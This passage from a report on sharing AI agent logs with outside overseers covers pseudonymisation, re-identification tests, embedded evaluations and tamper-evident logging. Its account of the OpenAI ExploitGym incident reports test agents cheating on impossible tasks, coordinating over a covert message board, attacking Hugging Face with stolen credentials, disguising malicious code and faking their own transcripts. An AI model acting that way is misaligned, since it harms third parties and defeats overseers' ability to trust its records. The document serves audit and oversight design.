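Another attack used no names or codes. The attacker knew how many records each customer had and looked for that number in the export. This identified the customer in 97 of 240 runs under each of the 15 methods, including the one that kept only metadata. Xu and colleagues then removed seven counters from the export that included comparison facts. After that, the attack found no matches, and the original diagnostic program still got all 210 faulty runs right. They did not repeat the test with the second program.

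A refund trace has similar counters, such as the number of emails the agent found and the amount of text it processed. Companies often treat these numbers as harmless, but they should delete any that the overseer's question doesn't require and replace others with broad ranges.

The experiment also included 144 runs in which a small language model operated the workflow. Field deletion again hid every wrong-customer fault. Even when the attack program was given only the model's explanations, its tool calls and the replies, it identified the customer in 127 of the 144 runs. Deleting the "customer" field gives little protection if the agent repeats the customer's details in its own words.

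These results are strong evidence against relying on ordinary redaction, but much weaker evidence that pseudonyms are safe. The customers and faults were invented, and the main workflows were scripted. The researchers also wrote their pseudonym software for the same identifier formats that the attack program searched for, so the zeros are evidence only that the software covered those formats. Nobody attacked the exports with an AI agent that could search the web, and the test data included nothing like a neighbour's email about a hospital stay.

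### A trading database without names

American financial regulators have already made a similar change on a very large scale. The Consolidated Audit Trail records orders in US shares and listed options, so that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the exchanges can investigate suspicious trading across the whole market. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) explains how it identifies customers without their names:

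1. The customer's broker turns their social security number into a code and sends it to a separate part of the system.
2. That part turns the code into a customer ID, which the broker never sees.
3. The database links the ID to every order, so regulators can follow one customer across brokers and exchanges.
4. A regulator who needs a name asks the broker for it.

Brokers have not had to report social security numbers since 2020, but they still had to report names, addresses and years of birth. In February 2025 the SEC exempted them from reporting these details for most individual customers, concluding that the benefits "no longer justify the associated risks". The January 2026 order made the change permanent, extended it to companies and foreign customers, and required the database's operator to delete the details it already held. CAT LLC (2025), the company through which the exchanges run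 the database, stressed that regulators could still get names from brokers.

One industry group criticised the change, warning that an attacker could reverse the brokers' codes by calculating the code for each of the billion possible social security numbers, which is how a programmer recovered New York's taxi numbers. At a million calculations a second, that would take about 17 minutes. The SEC accepted the exchanges' reply that the system has to keep the codes to recognise returning customers, and that it stores them in an isolated database that very few staff can access.

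Another group objected that once a regulator learns who is behind an ID, it can follow that person's trading indefinitely, including trades unrelated to the inquiry. The SEC pointed to its rules on access and record-keeping, which restrict misuse but still leave the regulator able to track the person.

An AI company could keep the list of names in the same way and give the overseer only pseudonyms. The overseer would ask for a name when an inquiry required one, and both sides would record the request. A private auditor can't compel a company to answer the way the SEC can compel a broker, so the contract should require the company to answer. Using new pseudonyms for each audit would prevent the indefinite tracking that worried the critics.

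However, trading records are much easier to prepare because they consist of fixed fields. Deleting the name field from an order removes the name. An agent trace would still need all the searching described above.

In November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the trading database from 29 exchanges and associations, with comments due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The regulator would then own the pseudonymous records, which makes it more important that someone else holds the names.

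### Protecting know-how

A detector for personal details won't flag a pricing formula or a clever way of testing software. *RedAct*, which measured how much other agents could learn from raw traces, also tests a way to prevent that learning. A language model reads the company's private instructions for a task and lists the items worth protecting, such as formulas, thresholds and choices of tool. A person removes duplicates from the list. Another model then makes the steps that reveal those items more general, while keeping the final answer, the tools and the order of events.

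On 75 specialised tasks, agents completed 68.0% of the steps without help and 76.5% with the private instructions. They completed 73.5% with lessons drawn from raw traces but only 67.5% with lessons from the rewritten ones, so the advantage disappeared. The list was essential, because when a model rewrote the traces without it, one set-up still kept about half of the advantage that the private instructions would have given.

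The rewriting removed 70.6% of the protected items and kept between 91.0% and 96.6% of the audit evidence (such as final answers, tool names and output fields), depending on the type. This fairly narrow measure doesn't show that an auditor could still detect misconduct.

In the refund case, the method could easily remove the $100 limit, which the auditor needs to judge the payments. The model would probably list the limit for protection because it is a threshold. The solution is to include comparison facts in the export, showing that each payment was below the limit and that the total was above it. Someone independent can check a sample of these facts against the raw traces.

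*RedAct* can also add watermarks, which are harmless extra actions that show up in the behaviour of a model trained on the traces. The most reliable kinds revealed copying in at least 93.6% of test runs, with false alarms in at most 1.9%. Because a watermark puts an action into the trace that the agent never took, a company shouldn't add one to evidence for an investigation, though it may be acceptable in a public dataset.

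### What a summary of the reasoning hides

Companies will often want to summarise an agent's chain of thought because it can reveal personal details and know-how. But an accurate summary can still leave out the agent's motive. For example, the summary "The agent issued the refund in two parts" omits that no manager was online, so the split no longer looks like a deliberate workaround.

It is better to keep the sentences around each important decision word for word, except for names and secrets, and shorten only the rest. Each cut should be labeled with how much text was removed and why. An overseer who doubts a cut should be able to compare the export with the original under supervision.

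### A test before release

British and European guidance is a good basis for a release test. The UK regulator, the ICO, recommends starting with the "motivated intruder" test, in which someone deliberately tries to identify people from the data. According to Boyes Turner, a law firm, the test assumes that the intruder is reasonably competent, has access to resources such as the internet, and may question people who know the individual. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* adds that companies should take a method of identifying people more seriously as it becomes cheaper and easier. The test should therefore now give the intruder an AI agent that can search the web.

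The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. Inside Privacy reports that the public could comment until 30 October. The draft has three criteria, which the law firms McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* and William Fry summarise:

- **No isolation:** no unique combination of details singles out one person.
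- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset.
- **No inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data.

The EDPB (2026) treats data that meets all three criteria as anonymous. If the data fails one, the company has to examine whether the failure would let someone identify a person in practice. The risk of that must be insignificant, but it need not be zero. Van Bael & Bellis (2026) note that a contractual ban on re-identification carries less weight than a ban in law, so an auditor's promise won't make an export anonymous.

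A detailed trace will often fail the criteria. For example, the payment service could probably match the refund export to its own record of Dana's two payments. When this happens, the company should treat the export as personal data, which means having a legal ground for sharing it and limiting who can read it. The criteria still help measure how much risk remains.

The company and the overseer should agree on the pass marks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the company can decide that whatever leaks it finds are acceptable, or the overseer can keep asking for more detail. For a batch of refund traces, the marks might be:

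| Test | Method | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Plant 300 invented names, keys and encoded addresses before editing | None remain |
| Isolation | An intruder tries to name the customers in 300 traces | No correct names |
| Linkage | The intruder tries to match the traces to records that the recipient could obtain | No more correct matches than guessing would give |
| Inference | The intruder guesses whether particular customers' traces mention health | No better than a guess based on the overall rate |
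| Usefulness | A reader looks for split refunds in 40 traces, 20 of which contain one | At least 38 of the verdicts that the raw traces support, with at most one false alarm |

The company knows who the customers are, so it can check the intruder's answers. The intruder should come from outside the team that prepared the export, as Imperial College's testers did when they attacked Anthropic's group descriptions. An outsider should also run the usefulness test, preferably using the overseer's methods.

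Zero failures in 300 attempts gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Either result applies only to traces like the ones in the test and to intruders with skills similar to the testers'. The planted details must therefore include partial names, misspellings and foreign scripts, and some of the traces should be unusual.

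If the export fails a test, the company should fix the cause and test it again on new traces, because passing on the old ones would only show that the software works on those. The company should also record its results and review them as attacks improve, as the ICO requires.

Sometimes no version of the export will pass both the privacy tests and the usefulness test, because the details that explain the failure also identify the person. Lowering a pass mark would defeat the purpose of the tests, so the overseer should instead read the raw traces on the company's own systems.

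## Letting outsiders read raw logs inside the company

At the highest level of access, an overseer reads the raw logs on the company's systems. Three researchers did this at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into another company's servers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into through the intended flaw, and agents that faced an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software through the same server, and one of them found a way to leave messages there for the others.

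About 1,200 agents used this message board. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They thought they might find clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 of them joined an attack on its servers.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

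1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they did?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of the hacking test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and everything after 13 July, although agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

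The outside reviewers worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's data systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset. They couldn't question the main model behind the attack either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The transcripts gave only rough start and end times, so they had to reconstruct the time of each action from clues such as an agent checking the clock.

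### Why the first 285 transcripts were too few

The original plan was a single visit of two days.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Little with confidence, because they didn't know what was missing |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The set held only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
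| 15–16 August | About 1,300, including the earlier ones | The set held just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To test how complete this set was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could find the agents that wrote only three of them in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

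After the first visit, the investigators had sent OpenAI a list of the broader data they wanted. They offered to go ahead without it if their report could describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would have taken much longer. OpenAI collected a new set after its own test confirmed how much was missing. This set included every ExploitGym run by the two models involved from 7 to 13 July in which the trace contained the message board's address. This time the investigators could identify the likely source of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages. This result gives 95% confidence that the agents in the set wrote at least 95% of the messages.

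The wider set changed the findings as well as the numbers. The investigators could now see who wrote and read most messages, so they could follow the large joint projects that led to the attack. They found that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was not a project stage, as they had thought, but the name of an agent that was giving hundreds of others their assignments.

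METR rightly praises OpenAI for sharing more when asked. But a less willing company could have stopped at 285 transcripts, leaving the public with a much poorer account of the attack. An access agreement should state at the start how traces will be selected and let the overseer check the selection against a second record, as the message board made possible here.

### Reading the logs with AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. Reading a 5-million-token transcript at 250 words a minute would take a person about 250 hours, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading.

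The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and searched the full set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents at a cost to themselves. Other agents studied the most striking cases and wrote reports on them. The investigators then read selected passages and many of the board's messages themselves. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators had time to use.

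Processing capacity mattered almost as much as the data. OpenAI let the team process 40 million tokens a minute at first, 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, twelve searches of the full set would take more than 32 hours at the first rate, most of a two-day visit, and just over three hours at the last. OpenAI's filters against hacking also interfered with the analysis until the company provided a version of the model without them. An access agreement should therefore specify how much text the overseer can process per minute, who pays for it, and which filters the company will switch off.

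The AI readers made mistakes that METR believes a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and labelled the code as temporary diagnostics. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reader review the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

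There was also a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model reading the evidence. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

These problems weaken some findings more than others. A quoted passage that a person has checked is good evidence that the behaviour occurred. Counts are less reliable. A search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. The weakest findings are those where the AI readers found nothing, because an early search for deception missed the faked entries that a later search found.

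METR says the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, which is hard to dispute. Future investigators could reduce the risk by running a second model from another developer on the company's machines and comparing the results. They could also plant made-up examples of misconduct in a test set and count how many each model finds.

### Longer stays inside the companies

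Some reviews look for unreported failures instead of investigating a known incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a four-week assessment of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR also reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents and wrote a private report for each company.

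In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and offices. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that they have roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and that the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

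Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but METR is at Anthropic by agreement and lacks the examiners' power to stay against the company's wishes.

OpenAI announced its own programme of embedded assessments in November. In these reviews, outside evaluators work inside the company, on its systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

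Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They want to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Their work covers training, tests and the models' use inside OpenAI, so they may see agents doing real work as well as being tested.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the most detailed terms. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. The agreement works as follows:

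- Transluce's staff work on site, on devices that OpenAI provides. They can use some of their own tools on the models.
- They can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, selected internal tests, and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs.
- They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
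- OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce.
- Transluce takes disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly.

The committee will receive the full findings even if OpenAI removes material from the public version. This is a useful protection, but the committee belongs to the foundation's board and is less independent than a regulator or a court. OpenAI's right to approve staff is reasonable for security checks, but the company could use it to keep out a critic. It should have to give a reason for each rejection, and Transluce should be free to publish how many there are.

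### Does OpenAI's programme go far enough?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. Many AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint but welcomes the programme, calling the partners credible and pointing out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but thinks the company appears to be retreating from Altman's much stronger promise.

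The critics are right that the difference matters, because evaluators who must request each dataset have to know, or guess, that it exists. At OpenAI in the summer, the investigators didn't get a nearly complete set of transcripts until their third visit, more than two weeks after they began, even though the company was cooperating. Someone who can search the logs directly might notice missing transcripts on the first day.

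Broad access puts users' privacy at risk, however, because evaluators with an employee's search tools could come across customers' traces that have nothing to do with their work. A good compromise would let evaluators search an index that lists every trace but shows only its date, model, task type and tools used. They could then open the full text of only those traces they can justify reading.

### What may staff tell an evaluator?

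An evaluator also depends on the company's employees, who know which logs exist and how to interpret them. Those employees may not know how much they are allowed to say.

Suppose an employee tells an evaluator about traces the company hadn't mentioned, and the company fires the employee for mishandling sensitive information. The employee replies that helping the evaluator was part of the job.

If nobody wrote down what employees may share with an evaluator, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company or the dismissed employee is right. A company does need to control who sends out its secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But employees who aren't sure what they may say will probably say less, and the evaluator won't know what they left out. This would damage an investigation even if the dismissal was fair.

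The company and the evaluator should therefore agree on written rules before the work starts and show them to the staff. The rules could let employees answer any question within the agreed scope, and could name someone to decide doubtful cases within a day. Employees should also be able to reach the evaluator without going through their manager. OpenAI's protocols for the November programme cover discussions with employees. Anthropic encouraged staff to treat the METR team like colleagues, which is more generous, but an employee worried about being fired would want to know exactly which subjects that covers.

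### Overseers can leak too

METR now works inside two competing developers and knows secrets about several others. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains how it tries to keep each company's secrets separate. It sorts information into six levels, from public information to information restricted to one project team. Only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can see its output. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer "the playful-panda lab", even among people who know which company it is.

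Technical controls back up these habits. Staff can log in to most services only from approved devices, and they can't share a document outside METR unless someone has marked it for sharing. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about leaks that software would miss, such as a calendar entry shown on a meeting room's display or a bet on a public prediction market. Even saying "we don't have access to that model" can leak information, because if staff later refuse to answer the same question, that would suggest METR now has access.

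These precautions did not prevent two security incidents in 2026, which METR (2026) disclosed in August. In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal server, using a control app the researcher had written with AI. A flaw in the app turned off the login without warning. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its secret key, and used METR's account for three weeks, stealing about $600,000 worth of usage. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data.

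The second incident was less costly but more relevant to agent logs. In early May, attackers were probing METR's public systems, apparently for access to advanced models. Around the same time, METR left a bug in its public transcript viewer that could have let an outsider read unpublished test results. The viewer's database should have held nothing sensitive, but someone had added model output that METR classes as sensitive, a category that covers private models and hidden chains of thought. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered it or read any private data.

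METR's barriers between projects couldn't protect the sensitive output in May because it was on the wrong side of them. METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones and hired a head of security. A developer can learn from METR's mistake by attaching a sensitivity label to each trace when the software records it, so that every later copy carries the label automatically.

Reading the traces on the company's own devices avoids most of this risk, because the evaluator has no database of them to lose. But sensitive material can still leave in the evaluator's drafts. After the first visit to OpenAI, the company sent the investigators' draft and some supporting material to their outside accounts so they could finish writing elsewhere. Their private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of raw reasoning. Overseers should keep such drafts in an encrypted folder that only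 the team can open, and delete them on an agreed date.

### What on-site access does for users

The traces that investigators at OpenAI read contained outsiders' private data, even though they came from a test. The agents had used stolen Hugging Face credentials and had taken over an online workspace that belonged to a customer of another company, where one of them found a login for an email account. The owners of these accounts had never used the agents, just as Tom had never used the lamp shop's. Traces of agents working for customers would contain much more of this kind of data.

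With on-site access, a trace like Dana's stays inside the company, which can record who opens it. But an outside evaluator still reads about her hospital stay. Under the GDPR, showing the evaluator the trace is a disclosure even if they don't take a copy, so the company has the same legal duties as if it had exported the trace.

AI readers could reduce this intrusion. At OpenAI, software went through all 1,300 transcripts, while the investigators mainly saw selected passages. A company could hide names and contact details by default in the passages that people read, and reveal each one only when the evaluator records a reason. The AI readers' reports would need the same treatment, since they may repeat what was in the traces.

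However, the software makes mistakes when it selects traces, so someone also has to read a random sample, including the traces of people whose agents did nothing wrong. The company should keep that sample no larger than the evaluator needs to answer the question. Evaluators should declare any connection to the company's customers, and one who recognises a person in a trace should pass that trace to a colleague. If Dana asks, the company should be able to tell her which organisation read her trace, when, and for what purpose.

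## Checking that shared logs are complete and unaltered

An auditor who receives 100 refund traces from the lamp shop sees only what the shop sent, and the shop may have left out the worst ones. Four things can go wrong, and each needs a different check.

| Problem | In the refund case | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The log never held the record | The software fails to log the second $90 payment | A second record that someone else keeps |
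| Someone changed the record later | The shop deletes the reasoning about the missing manager | A fingerprint of the log, held by an outsider |
| The sample flatters the company | The shop picks 100 refunds that went well | A sample that the overseer draws |
| A redaction hides more than its label admits | A cut marked "customer's address" also covers the $100 limit | Sealed redactions that the overseer can have opened |

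### Chaining the entries together

The fingerprint is a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the text. Changing one character of a log entry gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. A hash chain uses this to protect the order of a log as well as its contents:

1. The software writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It copies that hash into the second entry, then hashes the second entry as a whole.
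3. It carries on in this way, so every entry contains the hash of the one before.
4. Every hour, the company sends the latest hash and the number of entries to the overseer.

If the shop later deletes the words "no manager is online" from entry 5, the hash of entry 5 will no longer match the copy in entry 6. The shop can repair this by recalculating entry 6 and everything after it, which takes a computer a fraction of a second, but the final hash will then differ from the one the overseer holds.

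Without step 4, a chain gives almost no protection against the company itself. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening the genetic designs that AI agents produce, points out that anyone who controls both the log and the checking can rewrite the chain from any point. They can also cut off the end, because the first 900 entries of a longer chain also form a valid chain.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a hash chain of 10,000 log entries by editing and deleting entries at ten positions. Checking the chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but not changes to the last entry, because no later entry held its hash. The check also missed a complete alternative history with a valid chain of its own, which only a comparison with hashes deposited elsewhere exposed.

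### Proving one entry out of 1,024

The overseer can't check a single entry against the end of a chain without all the later entries, which the company may have good reasons not to share. A hash tree solves this problem. For a log of 1,024 entries, the software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing until, after ten rounds in total, a single hash is left, called the root. The company deposits the root and the number of entries with the overseer.

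Months later, the company wants to reveal only entry 1. It sends the entry with ten hashes, which cover:

- entry 2;
- entries 3–4, 5–8, 9–16 and 17–32;
- entries 33–64, 65–128 and 129–256;
- entries 257–512 and 513–1,024.

The overseer hashes entry 1, joins the result to the hash of entry 2 and hashes the pair. The overseer then joins this new hash to the one for entries 3–4, hashes that pair, and continues in the same way. After ten rounds, the result should equal the deposited root unless the company has changed entry 1.

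The common SHA-256 function produces 32-byte hashes, so the whole proof of 10 hashes is 320 bytes long. A log twice as long needs only one more hash, and a log of a million entries needs 20. The method is well established outside AI. *Right to History* (2026) notes that it protects billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs.

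### Why each entry needs a random salt

In that proof, the company gave the overseer the hash of entry 2 while keeping entry 2 secret. If the entry can only say "manager online: yes" or "manager online: no", the overseer can hash both and see which matches. The same kind of guessing recovered New York's taxi numbers.

The software can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number, to each entry before hashing it. A 128-bit salt has more than 10^38 possible values, so nobody can try them all. The company reveals an entry's salt along with the entry. Every entry needs its own salt, because a shared one would let anyone who had seen one entry test guesses about all the others.

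*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format that protects privacy by recording hashes of the agent's inputs and tool parameters instead of the text. Sharif asserts that one of these hashes, a fingerprint of the full content, cannot be reversed, but the draft's definitions do not call for a salt. Without one, a refund amount or a phone number would be easy to guess, though a long email would be safe.

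### Redactions that the overseer can count

Suppose the shop seals the eight entries of Dana's trace in a tree, then shares seven of them and only the hash of entry 4, which holds the emails about her hospital stay. The auditor can still rebuild the root, and so knows that the trace has eight entries and that the shop withheld exactly one. If the shop had dropped entry 4 without sending its hash, the root would not match. If the auditor later suspects that the emails prompted the split payment, the shop can show entry 4 on its own premises, and the auditor can use the hash to confirm that the text is what the shop originally sealed.

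Software can hash each field of a log entry separately, so that a shop can reveal the amount of a payment and withhold the customer's name. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, sets out an internet standard for doing this with signed records. In an early draft, the IETF's *SD-JWT* (2022), each field's hash is computed from its name, its value and a salt.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also use encryption. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives the keys to those three and can't work out the other keys. But the software derives the keys for each batch of entries from one batch key. If a court orders the company to hand over the batch key, the whole batch becomes readable.

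Free text is harder to check because once an editor replaces "Dana Reyes" with "Customer C1" in an email, the email no longer matches the hash of the original. Someone independent then has to compare the edited passages with the sealed originals, which they can do for a random sample. If 5% of the redactions hide more than is listed on their labels, comparing 60 of them at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

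### A sealed log can still be false

A hash shows that an entry hasn't changed since the company sealed it, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it or that the software recorded everything that happened.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested a hash chain on a coding agent's harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls and writes the log. They made the harness log falsely. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

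Logs can also lose material without bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects replies that contain several tool calls and doesn't record the reply or the rejection. With one model, it rejected replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs, and the resulting logs looked complete.

Careful reading is not a reliable way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked readers to identify the altered logs. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones.

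Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. The researchers' test environment separately kept a ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, and they looked for entries that appeared in only one of the two. On runs for which they had fixed all the rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why a second record is necessary. Suppose an agent made 40 refunds last March, all with approval. If it had also made a 41st without approval and never logged it, its log would be identical, so examining that log alone cannot establish that every refund had approval. Disproving the claim is easier, because one logged refund without approval is enough, provided the record of approvals is complete.

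Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log contains three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the entry might have been lost from the log, or a person might have used the account. Zhao calls the case "undecidable", and the auditor should name the record that would show which happened. Companies can avoid this problem by giving each agent an account that nobody else uses.

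### Recording outside the agent's reach

METR found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident altered parts of their own transcripts. An agent should therefore never be able to write to its own log, delete from it or use the keys that sign it. A separate program should record each action at a point the agent can't bypass.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording groups of agents, lists five such points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and tasks handed to other agents. The recorder numbers the entries at each point, so an investigator who finds number 41 followed by number 43 knows that one is missing. Sharif's draft would also require high-risk systems to record the authorisation before any action that moves money and the outcome afterwards, so an authorisation with no outcome would show the investigator where to look.

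These measures still miss any action that bypasses the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their system's goals. A recorder the agent can't tamper with may still be under the company's control, so the best second record is often one kept by someone else. For refunds, that is the payment service's record, which shows both $90 payments whatever the shop's log contains.

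*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Even if every receipt is genuine, some can be missing. Figuera also admits that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, though a regulator could give them one, at least for payments.

A second record is also a second store of personal data. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields the check needs. Matching the shop's refunds to the payment service's requires only an order number, an amount and a time, so the second record can leave out Dana's name and emails.

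### How many records to check

Software can match all 12,000 of the shop's refunds to the payment service's records in seconds, so there is no need to sample them. Sampling is for laborious checks, such as finding where in a very long transcript an agent wrote a particular message.

If a share p of the records is missing and the overseer checks n at random, the chance that every check succeeds is (1 − p)^n.

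| Share missing | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

If 1% of the records were missing, 100 random checks would still all succeed more than a third of the time. Even 300 checks are unlikely to find a handful of gaps, however important. If the shop had removed the traces of three split refunds out of 12,000, a random sample of 300 would have a 7% chance of including at least one of them.

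The arithmetic holds only if the overseer draws the sample. A company that chooses the 100 refunds itself can pick ones with good traces and be certain to pass, however many other traces are missing. The company should also deposit the root of its hash tree before it learns which records the overseer has picked, so that it can't alter those records first.

The overseer must also draw the sample from the second record and look for those entries in the agent's log. A sample drawn from the agent's log can't reveal missing entries, because it can include only entries that are already there. Financial auditors likewise start from outside evidence, such as a supplier's confirmation, and trace it into the company's books.

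METR's test at OpenAI started from the second record in this way, using 100 random messages from the agents' message board. METR traced 99 of them to a likely author but found the exact action that wrote the message for only 93. OpenAI had supplied a transcript for nearly every agent involved, but many transcripts were incomplete because they stopped early or because a reset of the agent's workspace had wiped part of the record. Based on 93 successes in 100, the transcripts probably captured between 86% and 97% of the activity.

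These figures cover only the message board, and the agents also communicated in other places. METR thought it unlikely that agents had edited the board before OpenAI copied it but couldn't rule that out, so a second record needs as much protection from editing as the first.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary. If a company gives hashes of its logs to an outside party while its agents are running, investigators can test such an assurance themselves.

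### What sealing costs, and who does it

Sealing logs can take so little time, storage and money that none of these is a good reason to leave them unsealed. Agent Flight Recorder, which combines a chain, a tree and deposits on a public blockchain, took about 48 millionths of a second per entry. It stored 512 bytes per entry, compared with 272 for an ordinary log. Depositing one root for every 100 entries would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If each of the shop's 12,000 refunds produced eight entries, the log would take up 49 megabytes and the deposits would cost about $2.20 on the cheaper network. The measurements come from a prototype tested mostly on artificial workloads, and the fees are estimates from a test network.

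*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured a system that also checks each action before allowing it and found a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is still too short for a customer to notice.

Most audits don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider one worthwhile when two parties in a dispute have no neutral body they both trust. A company with a regulator or named auditor can instead send them the root, which reveals nothing about the logs' contents, or have an outside authority timestamp it, as *Mandato* (2026) proposes.

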